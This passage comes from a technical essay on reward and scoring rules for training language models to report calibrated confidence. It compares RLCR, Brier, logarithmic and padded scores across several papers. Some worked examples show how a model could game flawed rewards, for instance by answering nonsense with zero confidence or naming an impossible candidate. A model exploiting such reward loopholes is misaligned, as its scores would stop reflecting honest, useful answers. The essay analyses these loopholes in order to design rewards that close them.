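| Correctness and logarithmic | −0.07 | −0.31 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Correctness and 0.22 × logarithmic, clipped at 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.002 | never |

### All the rewards that have both properties

Tan and colleagues start from the rewards themselves and ask which pairs of smooth functions $f$ and $g$ make honest confidence optimal and also make the likeliest answer the best one to give. Their theorem has three conditions. There must be a function $h$ with

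$$h(q) = \frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q},$$

$h$ must never be positive, and $f$ must be at least as large as $g$ as the confidence approaches zero. If $h$ is negative everywhere, both incentives are strict, meaning that only the honest confidence maximizes the expected reward and an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

Properness makes $p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p)$ equal to zero, and rearranging this gives the two fractions in the equation for $h$. So once a developer chooses how the reward for a right answer grows with confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer is fixed up to a constant. In terms of $h$, the slope of the expected reward is $(q-p)\,h(q)$. If $h$ is negative, the expected reward rises until $q$ reaches $p$ and then falls, so it is highest when $q = p$.

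The function $h$ also describes $G(p)$, the convex curve behind every proper rule, because the second derivative of $G(p)$ is $-h(p)$. For RLCR, this second derivative is 2 at every confidence. For the logarithmic score, it is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, which grows so fast near zero that its integral there is infinite. The slope of $G$ therefore starts at negative infinity, and adding a finite correctness reward cannot make it positive there. RLVR has $h=0$ throughout, so it meets the conditions only in the weak sense, and a model earns the same reward whatever confidence it states.

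A score with an unbounded penalty can still meet the conditions. Tan and colleagues test one they call the Brier-log hybrid, which gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer given with full confidence is infinite. But right and wrong answers both score 0 at zero confidence, so the conditions hold, and the honest replies in the example have expected scores of 0.23, 0.05 and 0.005, against 0 for nonsense. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for *right* answers given with low confidence is unlimited.

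The choice of $h$ matters for a model that can't state its probabilities exactly. Under RLCR, a report that is off by 0.2 in either direction lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, a model whose answer has probability 0.6 lowers its expected reward by 0.08 if it states 0.8 and by 0.04 if it states 0.4, so a model that is unsure of its probability should err toward a lower number. Tan and colleagues construct one family of rewards that favors underconfidence and another that favors overconfidence, and all of these rewards still favor the best answer. They also show that a model limited to whole percentages should state one of the two on either side of its true probability.

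Tan and colleagues present their theorem as a generalization of the one by Damani and colleagues, because the bonus for correctness may now vary with confidence. The gain in generality is smaller than it sounds. Given any proper pair $f$ and $g$, one can pick a constant $L$ and get a proper scoring rule with penalties $S(q,1) = L - f(q)$ and $S(q,0) = -g(q)$, and the earlier theorem's condition becomes $f \ge g$. The new contribution is a recipe in which one chooses any suitable $h$, integrates it to get both rewards, and checks them at one point.

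### Averaging penalties for guessing

The same family of rewards also comes out of work on when a model should decline to answer. Wu and colleagues build on a proposal by Adam Kalai and colleagues to announce a threshold $t$ with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct is then worth

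$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$.

Now suppose that nobody announces a threshold and the model states its confidence $q$ instead. For each possible $t$, the scorer counts the answer as given if $q \ge t$ and as "I don't know" otherwise, and then averages the points over all thresholds with some weight $w(t)$. The rewards become

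$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

With the weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals are

$$f(q) = \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2.$$

One can read the RLCR reward as the average benefit to users who differ in how sure they need to be before they rely on an answer.

Putting equal weight on every threshold gives the Brier-log hybrid. Weighting each threshold $t$ by $1/t$ gives the logarithmic reward, but the total weight is infinite because of the thresholds near zero. Leaving out the thresholds below $\varepsilon$ and above $1-\varepsilon$ gives the clipped logarithmic reward.

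Tan and colleagues prove that a reward keeps both incentives exactly when it is an average of this kind plus two constants, with the constant for right answers at least as large as the one for wrong answers. The averages work because, at a single threshold, the expected reward for an honest report is zero until $p$ reaches $t$ and then rises in a straight line. That curve never falls, so an average of such curves never falls either.

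Wu and colleagues derive RLCR with equal weight on every threshold, which is equivalent to the weight $2(1-t)$ because they first rescale the points. In their version, a right answer always earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" $2t-1$. This multiplies each threshold's points by $2(1-t)$ and adds an amount that doesn't depend on what the model does. They had also tried announcing a random threshold in each training prompt, but the threshold barely affected the model's refusals.

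Sometimes a developer wants a model to abstain when it is unsure, because a wrong answer could do harm. Tan and colleagues describe $t$ as the threshold below which abstaining is better. They suggest subtracting constants from a good reward, $f(t)$ for right answers and $g(t)$ for wrong ones, so that the expected reward for an answer given with honest confidence rises with its probability $p$ of being right only when $p$ is above $t$. Under RLCR, this expected reward becomes $(p-t)^2$. But a refusal that the grader marks wrong, given with confidence 0, earns $t^2$, so it beats every answer with probability below $2t$. With $t=0.3$ the model should abstain unless it is at least 60% sure, and with $t$ above 0.5 it should never answer. If the grader can recognize "I don't know", the developer can more simply keep RLCR unchanged and reward abstaining with $t^2$. An answer given with honest confidence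 then earns $p^2$ on average, so the model abstains exactly when its best answer has probability below $t$.

Much of this mathematics is sixty years old and comes from educational testing. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) looked for ways to score students' probabilities for test answers so that only honesty gives the best expected score. Tan and colleagues note that the paper's general formula differs from the average over thresholds only in the limits of the integral for wrong answers. Shuford and colleagues also describe a "truncated logarithmic scoring system", which is close to the clipping repair, and consider a fixed bonus for including the correct answer among the options a student lists. Their general formula guarantees honesty but not the best-answer incentive. That incentive isn't needed when a student rates both printed answers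 to a two-answer question, because the student can't swap in an answer that is certain to be wrong.

### Experts who recommend an action

Economists and computer scientists had studied a closely related problem before anyone trained language models this way. A firm asks a consultant to recommend one of several actions and to forecast the result. The firm takes the recommended action, then pays the consultant based on the forecast and the actual result. If the pay depends only on the forecast's accuracy, the consultant does best by recommending the action with the most predictable outcome, even if that outcome is bad. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the best action leads to one of $m$ equally likely outcomes and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under a version of the Brier score that gives a perfect forecast 1, an honest consultant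 expects to earn $1/m$ for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules lead the consultant to recommend the best action and forecast its value honestly. They find that the payment must be a multiple of the firm's gain, plus an amount that depends only on the report. The multiple may change with the report but must never be negative. The answer-and-confidence format fits this setting if the actions are the candidate answers and the firm gains 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The multiple is then $f(q)-g(q)$, the extra reward for being right at the stated confidence, so the condition is again that $f$ is at least as large as $g$. They also prove that the honest-report value must be a convex curve whose slope is this multiple.

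So their characterization already covers the right-or-wrong case, apart from details at the endpoints. They trace the two-outcome case back to Othman and Sandholm, who characterized all its differentiable payment rules in 2010. A year earlier, Shi, Conitzer and Guo had asked how to pay forecasters so that they gain nothing by sabotaging the outcome they forecast. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues cites this literature, and Tan and colleagues call the study of proper scoring rules that also reward accuracy "relatively underexplored". The recent papers do add explicit rewards for training language models and the link to penalties for guessing.

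Oesterheld and Conitzer also offer an intuition for why a correctness reward works by describing a payment rule as a sale of shares in the firm's project. Suppose one share in an answer pays 1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Under RLCR, a model that states confidence $q$ in effect buys $2q$ shares in its answer for a total of $q^2$. The next share always costs $q$, so the model should keep buying until that price equals the probability $p$ that its answer is right. At $p=0.6$, it buys 1.2 shares for 0.36 and their expected payout is 0.72, so its expected profit is 0.36. Shares in a likelier answer have a higher expected payout, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right.

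Under the Brier score alone, a model with confidence $q$ in its answer in effect holds $2q-1$ shares in it, where each share adds one point to the reward if the answer is correct. When $q$ is below one half, this number is negative, so the model has shorted its own answer and scores higher if that answer is wrong. The correctness reward adds $L$ shares. One share is enough to offset the largest short position possible under the Brier score, but not under the doubled Brier score, where the model can be short by two shares, or under the logarithmic score, where the short position has no limit. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no expert should be able to sell the project short.

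Their results also cover answers that can earn partial credit, which Tan and colleagues leave for future work. With more than two possible outcomes, a reward that makes the answer with the highest expected mark the best one to submit can strictly reward honesty only about that expected mark, not about the rest of the forecast. Suppose one essay is certain to get half marks and another is equally likely to get full marks or none. Both have an expected mark of one half, so the reward can't also give the model a strict incentive to say which kind it has written. When answers are simply right or wrong, this limit doesn't matter, because the expected mark is the probability of being right, which describes the whole forecast.

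*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by Craig Boutilier, considers a consultant who also cares which action the firm takes. The consultant has a reason to slant the forecast unless the payment offsets that interest. Similarly, when another part of a model's reward favors certain answers, such as short ones, the condition $f \ge g$ no longer guarantees that the model gives its most likely answer.

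### What an answer key adds

A firm that takes one action never finds out what the others would have led to. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the forecasts for those other actions become counterfactuals that nobody can check. This matters when the firm asks an expert to forecast the result of every action and then takes the action that looks best, because the expert can influence which forecast the firm gets to check.

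Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can reward both the best action and honest confidence when a firm always takes the action that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates the result. Suppose there are two outcomes and symmetric means that the rule scores success and failure alike, as the Brier score does. The expected score for an honest report is then the same at success probabilities of 0 and 1, so it can't keep rising with the probability of success, as it must to favor the best action. A correctness reward breaks the symmetry, so the result doesn't apply.

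The firm can also choose at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that to make honest forecasts strictly best for every action, the firm must give each action some chance of being chosen. It then divides the score by the probability of the action it took, so that rarely chosen actions count for more. On average, the expert's score is the same as if the firm had tested every forecast. But the firm must sometimes take an action it believes is bad. *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids this by having at least two experts compete for a fixed total, and *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other solutions, including scores based on a substitute outcome that doesn't depend on the decision.

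A developer with an answer key doesn't need any of these, because the key shows whether A, B and C are right no matter which one the model submits. A developer can still recreate the firm's problem by scoring only one of the answers. Suppose the model in the example reports probabilities for A, B and C that sum to 1, and the developer applies the Brier score only to the answer with the highest probability. If the model reports honestly, that answer is A, and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the model instead reports 0.33 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.34 for C, the developer scores C, and the expected score improves to $(0.34-0.1)^2 + 0.09 \approx 0.15$. Scoring all three probabilities against the key removes this advantage, because the model can no longer choose which of its forecasts counts.

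## Proofs about scoring a full distribution or a short list

When the developer scores all three probabilities, the model can report whatever it likes for A, B and C, but the same three events always count. Let $p_j$ be the true probability of candidate $j$ and $r_j$ the reported one. The yes-or-no formula applies to each candidate separately, so the expected Brier score is

$$\sum_j (r_j-p_j)^2 + \sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

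The reported probabilities affect only the first sum, which is zero when they all equal the true probabilities and positive otherwise. The second sum is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.54, and its terms are the expected Brier scores for answering A, B or C with honest confidence. In the answer-and-confidence format, the model receives only the penalty for the answer it chooses, so it does best by choosing C, which has the smallest penalty. A model that reports a full distribution receives all three penalties, whatever probabilities it reports.

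The tricks from the earlier examples now fail. A model that puts all its probability on a random string of letters scores 2, the worst possible score, because it is off by 1 on the string and by 1 on the right answer. Reporting 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 now gives 0.67 instead of 0.54.

An honest report still scores better when the model is more certain. Its expected Brier score is 0 if the model is sure of one candidate and 0.67 if it finds all three equally likely. But the question fixes the events, so the model can't become more certain by switching to another event. It needs new information, such as a weather forecaster gets by looking at the radar.

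### Reading off the answer

The developer can still give the user a single answer by displaying the candidate with the highest reported probability, which is A if the model is honest. The developer makes this choice after the scoring, so it doesn't affect the score, and no correctness reward is needed.

An inaccurate report can rank the wrong candidate first, and the penalty may be small. If the model reports 0.45 for both A and B, they tie, and the expected Brier score rises by only 0.045. In general, displaying an answer that is less likely than the best one by $d$ raises the expected Brier score by at least $d^2/2$. Under RLCR, by contrast, answering B instead of A with honest confidence lowers the expected reward by 0.27.

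A developer who cares most about the displayed answer can add a correctness reward for it without weakening the incentive to report honestly. A rule that gives a point when the top-rated candidate is right is proper, though not strictly proper. The honest report maximizes both parts of the reward, and the Brier part makes it the only report that does.

Multiple-choice tests suit this format because they supply the candidates. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) asks language models for a probability for every choice and applies the Brier score. On ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark, the results agreed with ordinary right-or-wrong marking at 0.86. Rewording the instructions gave 0.93, and shuffling the choices gave 0.96. Asking for a distribution thus changed the results more than either prompt edit did, as expected, because the Brier score also measures the probabilities.

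### What the Brier and logarithmic scores use

The logarithmic score needs no correctness reward when the model reports a full distribution, but no finite correctness reward can fix it when the model reports only an answer and its confidence. In the example, an honest report of the full distribution has an expected logarithmic score of −0.90, and every other report has a lower expected score.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the right answer, while the Brier score uses every entry. Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, and A is right. One forecast gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have a logarithmic score of −0.51, but their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.24, because the Brier score penalizes a forecast more for concentrating its remaining probability on one wrong candidate. Both rules are strictly proper, so under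 either one a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true probabilities. The logarithmic score suits someone who cares only about how much probability the right answer received, provided that no forecast gives the right answer a probability of zero, which would make the average negative infinity.

The two scores also differ when the probabilities don't sum to 1, which can happen when a language model writes them out as text. Under the logarithmic score, a model that reports 1 for every candidate gets a perfect 0 whatever the outcome, so the developer must require the numbers to sum to 1 or rescale them. The Brier score doesn't need this step because its expected value is lowest at the true probabilities even if the model can report any numbers.

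### Which summaries a score can elicit

Most users don't need the whole distribution. Statisticians call a summary of a distribution elicitable if some score makes reporting its true value the single best strategy. Gneiting credits the definition to Osband in 1985 and to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008. The mean is elicitable with squared error, and the median with absolute error. The most likely answer in a finite list of candidates is also elicitable, with a score that gives a point for a right answer.

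*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) uses a test due to Osband to show that the probability of the most likely candidate is not elicitable by itself. Suppose a question has two candidates, A and B, and the model reports only a number, without saying which candidate it belongs to. The model should report 0.7 whether it assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B or the reverse. A score that elicits the number must therefore give 0.7 a better expected score than 0.5 under both distributions. If the model instead assigns 0.5 to each candidate, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under those two distributions, so 0.7 must again do better than 0.5. But the correct report in that case is 0.5, so no such score exists.

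The number becomes elicitable if the model also names the answer. Frongillo and Kash prove this as part of a general theorem about decisions. An expert chooses one of several actions and states what it is worth on average. Let $X_a$ be the payoff from action $a$ and $q$ the stated expected payoff. Choose a convex curve $g$ whose slope is positive and increasing, and reward the expert with

$$g(q) + g'(q)\,(X_a - q).$$

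If the action's true expected payoff is $v$, this reward is on average the height at $v$ of the tangent drawn at $q$. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the expert does best to state $q=v$ and then expects $g(v)$. Since $g$ rises with $v$, the best action to choose is the one with the highest expected payoff. (The paper states the theorem with losses, so its signs are reversed.)

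For a question with candidate answers, let $X_a$ be 1 if answer $a$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's expected payoff is then its probability of being right. Choosing $g(q)=q^2$ gives

$$q^2 + 2q(X_a-q) = 2qX_a - q^2,$$

which is $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. This is exactly the RLCR reward, so a theorem from 2018 already implies that RLCR favors the likeliest answer with honest confidence. Frongillo and Kash apply their theorem to the likeliest candidate and its probability, but they leave the curve open. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also treats the answer and its probability as one property, and describes the loss of Damani and colleagues as strictly proper for the pair.

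Naming the answer greatly reduces how much a model has to report. Frongillo and Kash note that if every reported number had to be elicitable separately, finding the highest probability among $K$ candidates would take $K-1$ numbers. For a hundred candidates, that is 99 numbers, whereas reporting the most likely answer with its probability takes one answer and one number.

The same theorem covers forecasts of quantities. No score gives a forecaster a strict incentive to report the true variance of tomorrow's temperature alone, but a score can do so for the mean and variance together, because the variance is the expected squared error of the best forecast, the mean. The theorem also applies if a grader accepts any number within a fixed distance of the truth. The best answer is then the center of the fixed-width interval that contains the most probability. Frongillo and Kash suspect that a score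 for that center would be hard to optimize in practice, so training a model with it may be difficult even though the incentive is right.

### Top lists and padded scores

Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that top lists of any fixed length are elicitable. To score a list that names $k$ of $m$ candidates, the scorer divides the unassigned probability evenly among the other $m-k$ candidates, then applies a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, to the resulting full distribution.

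In the three-candidate example, a model that answers "A, 0.6" leaves 0.4 unassigned, so B and C get 0.2 each. The padded Brier score is 0.24 if A is right and 1.04 if B or C is. With A right 60% of the time, the expected score is 0.56. An honest full distribution has an expected score of 0.54, so leaving out how the remaining 0.4 is split between B and C raises the expected score by only 0.02.

For one answer with honest confidence $p$, the expected padded Brier score is

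$$1 - p^2 - \frac{(1-p)^2}{m-1}.$$

This result doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is actually distributed, because all the unlisted candidates get the same padded probability and a wrong answer therefore gets the same score whichever of them is right. Resin proves the corresponding result for longer lists and for every proper scoring rule that treats the candidates alike.

The score falls as $p$ rises, as it should, only when $p$ is above $1/m$. Below that, a less likely answer scores better, and the model can exploit this. Suppose the model believes that A and B have probability 0.5 each and that C is impossible. If it honestly answers "A, 0.5", the padded distribution is 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, and the expected score is 0.625. If it answers "C, 0", the padded distribution is 0.5, 0.5, 0, which matches its beliefs, and the expected score is 0.5. The model gets a better score by naming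 an impossible answer because ruling out C conveys more than naming A does.

Resin rules this out by requiring lists to be valid, meaning that no unlisted candidate gets a higher padded probability than a listed one. "C, 0" is invalid because padding gives A and B 0.5 each. "B, 0.3" in the running example is also invalid, because padding gives A and C 0.35 each, so B couldn't be the likeliest candidate. For a single answer, validity means a confidence of at least $1/m$. Among valid lists of a given length, the one with the likeliest answers and their true probabilities has the best expected score.

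A developer can't count on a language model to write only valid lists. One option is to give every invalid list an infinitely bad score. Resin proposes the milder approach of repeatedly removing the entry with the lowest confidence until the list is valid, then scoring what remains and adding a fixed penalty. This leaves "C, 0" empty, so the scorer assigns one third to each candidate. The resulting score is 0.667 plus the penalty, which is worse than the honest answer's 0.625.

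The penalty matters even when cutting the list already removes the advantage. Suppose four candidates have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model lists the first at 0.4 and the second at 0.1. Padding gives the other two candidates 0.25 each, so the list is invalid and the scorer removes the second entry. Padding then spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other three candidates, which happens to reproduce the true distribution. Without a penalty, the model would get the best possible expected score despite misstating a probability.

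### From padded scores to RLCR

A short calculation connects padded scores with RLCR. If the model gives one answer with confidence $q$ and there are $m$ candidates, the padded Brier score is

$$(1-q)^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{m-1}$$

for a right answer and

$$1 + q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2 - 2(1-q)}{m-1}$$

for a wrong one. As the number of candidates grows, the fractions vanish. The score approaches $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $1+q^2$ if it is wrong. In other words, it approaches 0 for a right answer or 1 for a wrong one, plus the squared error of the stated confidence. That is one minus the RLCR reward.

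The table follows the answer "A, 0.6" as the number of candidates increases. The expected score assumes that A really has probability 0.6.

| Candidates | Lowest valid confidence | Score if A is right | Score if A is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.240 | 1.040 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.178 | 1.289 | 0.622 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.160 | 1.359 | 0.640 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.160 | 1.360 | 0.640 |

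The calculation shows where RLCR's correctness reward comes from. When the model's answer is wrong, the right answer is a candidate it didn't name. With very many candidates, the padding gives that candidate a probability close to zero, so the squared error on it is close to 1. The correctness reward of 1 is the Brier score's ordinary penalty for giving the right answer almost no probability.

The limit also explains why RLCR doesn't need a rule about valid lists. Without such a rule, naming an impossible candidate at confidence 0 improves the padded score whenever the best answer has probability below $2/m$. This threshold falls from 0.67 with three candidates to 0.002 with a thousand, and to zero in the limit.

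The logarithmic score has no such limit. With padding, it is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q) - \ln(m-1)$ for a wrong one. Apart from a constant, this is the yes-or-no logarithmic score plus a reward of $\ln(m-1)$ for being correct. The reward is 4.6 for a hundred candidates and grows without bound as candidates are added. This is consistent with the earlier result that no finite reward is enough for the logarithmic score at every confidence.

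In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) derive the RLCR reward more directly. They start from the Brier score for several candidates and assume that the model gives probability 0 to every answer except the one it names. They concede in a footnote that this is "technically incorrect", since a model with confidence 0.6 presumably gives some probability to other outcomes. Padding avoids the assumption because the remaining 0.4, when spread across enough candidates, adds almost nothing to the sum of squares.

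### What one confidence leaves out

Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 might all be on one other answer, or it might be split evenly among four. The model's reply is the same in both cases, and so is its expected RLCR reward, 0.36. The expected Brier score of the honest full distribution is 0.48 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. A physician reading a diagnosis would want to know which case applies, because one test might settle a choice between two diseases but not a choice among five.

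Adding a second answer to a list of one often gives most of the improvement that the full distribution would. Resin computes expected padded Brier scores, where lower is better, for five candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. An honest list of one answer scores 0.688, a list of two scores 0.587, and the full distribution scores 0.586. When the probabilities are 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15, listing more answers barely improves the score, since the list of one scores 0.797 and the full distribution 0.794.

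Resin also proves a bound for lists that omit less probability than they give to their least likely entry. If such a list is honest and omits a probability of 0.06, its expected Brier score is less than 6% worse than the full distribution's. The padded logarithmic score has no such guarantee. For example, if two of five candidates have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, an honest one-entry list is 25% worse than the full distribution under the logarithmic score and 0.4% worse under the Brier score. Resin therefore recommends the padded Brier score for comparing lists of different lengths.

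Padding also lets us compare models that choose different answers, because every score then depends on which candidate is right. The comparison still favors models that report more of their distribution. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, an honest full distribution scores 0.48 on average and an honest single answer scores 0.56 (lower is better), even if both models have the same information. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) pads a single stated confidence by spreading the remaining probability evenly. It also reports the Brier score of that confidence alone, because the padded score includes the effect of the even spread.

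Mucsányi and colleagues prove that the Brier score of a full distribution is never lower than the yes-or-no Brier score of its highest probability, whichever candidate is right. In the running example, the honest distribution's expected score is 0.54 on the full-distribution measure and 0.24 on the yes-or-no measure. Comparing the two scores directly would be a mistake, because a model could appear to get much worse only because an evaluator switched formulas.

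*WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, scores multiple-choice questions using only the selected option and the model's confidence $q$ in it. The score is $(1-q)^2$ if the option is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. The paper calls this a "reduced multiclass scoring rule", but it is the confidence-only Brier score, which omits the penalty for giving the right option too little probability and can reward a model for picking a wrong one. The benchmark also reports accuracy, so a model that did this would be easy to spot. Since the options are known, padding would fix the score by spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other options. On a question with four options, a wrong answer at confidence 0.6 would then score 1.15 instead of 0.36.

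### Lists for open-ended questions

Full distributions are hardest to use when nobody can list the possible answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5%. They argue that the most important forecasts often concern possibilities nobody has anticipated, so a fixed list would leave out the answers that require imagination.

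When the model writes the list, it again partly chooses what it is scored on. Averaging the squared errors over the listed answers brings back the earlier problem, because a list of nonsense answers at confidence 0 has no error. Puri and colleagues, who train models to list several answers, subtract such an average from a reward for correctness.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) has models forecast news events by naming up to five outcomes, with probabilities that sum to at most 1. The score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over the named outcomes and the true one, which counts as having probability 0 if the model didn't name it. A model scores 0 if it names nothing and −1 if it puts all the probability on a wrong outcome.

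Goel and colleagues prove that honest probabilities are best for any given list. Their formula for the expected score is

$$\sum_{j\in\text{list}} p_j^2 - \sum_{j\in\text{list}} (q_j-p_j)^2,$$

where $q_j$ is the stated probability of outcome $j$ and $p_j$ the true one. Although their theorem takes the list as given, the formula also settles which list is best. An honest list is worth the sum of the squared probabilities of its entries, so the model should name the likeliest outcomes. In the running example, A alone is worth 0.36, A and B together 0.45, and all three 0.46. With one outcome the score is the RLCR reward, and for longer lists it is one minus the limit of Resin's padded Brier score. It therefore extends RLCR to lists without anyone having to count the candidates.

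Naming another outcome adds $2p_jq_j - q_j^2$ to the expected score, where $p_j$ is the outcome's true probability and $q_j$ is its stated probability. This is positive as long as the stated probability is less than twice the true one. A model that lists an outcome at 10% when its true probability is 2% would get a higher expected score by leaving it out.

A catch-all entry such as "other" is safe if the model doesn't choose the named candidates, because "other" is then just one more candidate. But suppose the model names one answer and gives the rest of its probability to "other", which the scorer treats as right whenever the named answer is wrong. The Brier score over these two entries is the doubled yes-or-no score again, this time with no correctness reward, so the model can score perfectly by naming nonsense and giving "other" a probability of 1. The *FutureSim* score avoids this problem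 because it gives no credit for unassigned probability when an unnamed outcome occurs.

Scoring also requires deciding which answers are the same. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to "Geoffrey Hinton", 0.3 to "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" and 0.4 to a rival. Choosing the largest entry would select the rival, although the model gives Hinton 0.6 in total. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups equivalent wordings and averages the confidences within each group before checking that they sum to 1. Averaging makes sense when the model rates each wording separately, since both wordings should then get 0.6, but when the wordings share one distribution, their probabilities must be added.

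Usually another language model does the matching. Chandak and colleagues found that two such graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check by the team found the graders at least 95% accurate. The proof by Goel and colleagues assumes that the matching is perfect and that no two entries on a list mean the same thing. Each entry also needs its own check, which is why *FutureSim* stops at five outcomes. Grading a full run takes more than 10,000 queries and costs less than $50, excluding the cost of running the tested model. That is a small expense for a benchmark, but grading would cost more in training, where a model may answer millions of times.

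Another approach scores a sample of answers instead of a list. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) applies kernel scores, a family of proper rules, to systems that generate text, images or audio. A kernel score requires only a measure of similarity between two outputs. If similarity is 1 for equivalent answers and 0 for all others, the score is the chance that two sampled answers agree, minus twice the chance that a sampled answer is right. Adding 1 gives the ordinary Brier score for several candidates.

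Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Two of its answers agree with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If A is right, the score is 0.46 − 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 0.26, the same as for a written distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A developer can estimate the chance that two answers agree and the chance that an answer is right by sampling repeatedly, without knowing all the candidates. But this measures how often the model gives each answer, which may differ from the probabilities it would state if asked.

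## Training experiments with several answers or a distribution

A reply with one answer and one confidence gives the model's probability for only that answer, but a researcher can collect probabilities for other answers by asking the same question many times. Damani and colleagues did this to test whether a model's confidences are consistent with each other. For each distinct answer to a question, they averaged the stated confidence over the replies that gave it, then added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1, and exactly 1 if the sampled answers cover every possibility.

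In the running example, a model passes if its average confidence is 0.6 when it answers A, 0.3 when it answers B and 0.1 when it answers C, because these add up to 1. If the averages are instead 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 2.1, so at least some of the confidences are too high.

The RLCR model's totals clustered tightly around 1 on HotpotQA, the question-answering dataset it was trained on. On other datasets, its totals exceeded 1 but were closer to 1 than those of the model trained only on correctness.

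### Why separate scores allow contradictions

A model that earned the highest possible RLCR reward on every question would pass this test, because each stated confidence would equal the answer's true probability, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't total more than 1. But RLCR scores each reply without comparing it to other replies to the same question, so a real model can be well calibrated overall and still fail the test.

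Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.8. On 60 of 100 questions it always gives the right answer. On the other 40 it gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Its accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, but on each of those 40 questions its confidences in the two answers add up to 1.6. Its Brier score is 0.16. Stating 0.5 on the 40 questions and 1 on the rest would lower the score to 0.10, so the reward does favor coherence. But to earn the extra reward, the model has to recognize from a single line of reasoning that another attempt might have reached a different answer.

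The test can miss errors too. A model that always gives the same answer can't fail it, and a model that states 0.5 for each of two answers gets a total of 1 even if the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Sampling more replies can also produce more distinct answers, which raises the total.

Random variation in the stated numbers probably doesn't explain why the totals exceed 1. When Damani and colleagues kept an answer fixed and had the model repeat only its analysis and confidence, the confidence usually changed little. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* proposes a stricter check: rewording the question. If the confidences hardly change under rewording but still don't sum to 1, the problem is in the model's beliefs, not in how they were measured.

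Part of the excess depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the total confidence that models gave to the four options of multiple-choice questions. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer and about 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. In the answer-and-confidence format, the model always rates its own answer.

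One remedy is to have the model invent rival answers, rate each in a separate prompt, and use the ratings to normalize its confidence in the original answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) finds that this gives better calibration than rating all the candidates in one prompt. The paper also points out that a single prompt hides contradictions between the ratings, because a model that sees all the candidates together can make the numbers add up. The training methods below share this drawback because they put several answers in one reply.

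### A reward for several answers

Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to lists. Their method, Multi-Answer RLCR, has the model reason once and then write $K$ distinct answers with a confidence for each. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2.$$

With $K=1$ this is RLCR. For longer lists, each confidence still has its own Brier term, so honest confidence remains the best report for every answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then adds

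$$p - \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

to the expected reward. The slope of this expression is $1 - \frac{1}{K} + \frac{2p}{K}$, which is positive for every $p$ above zero. Replacing an answer with a less likely one therefore always lowers the expected reward.

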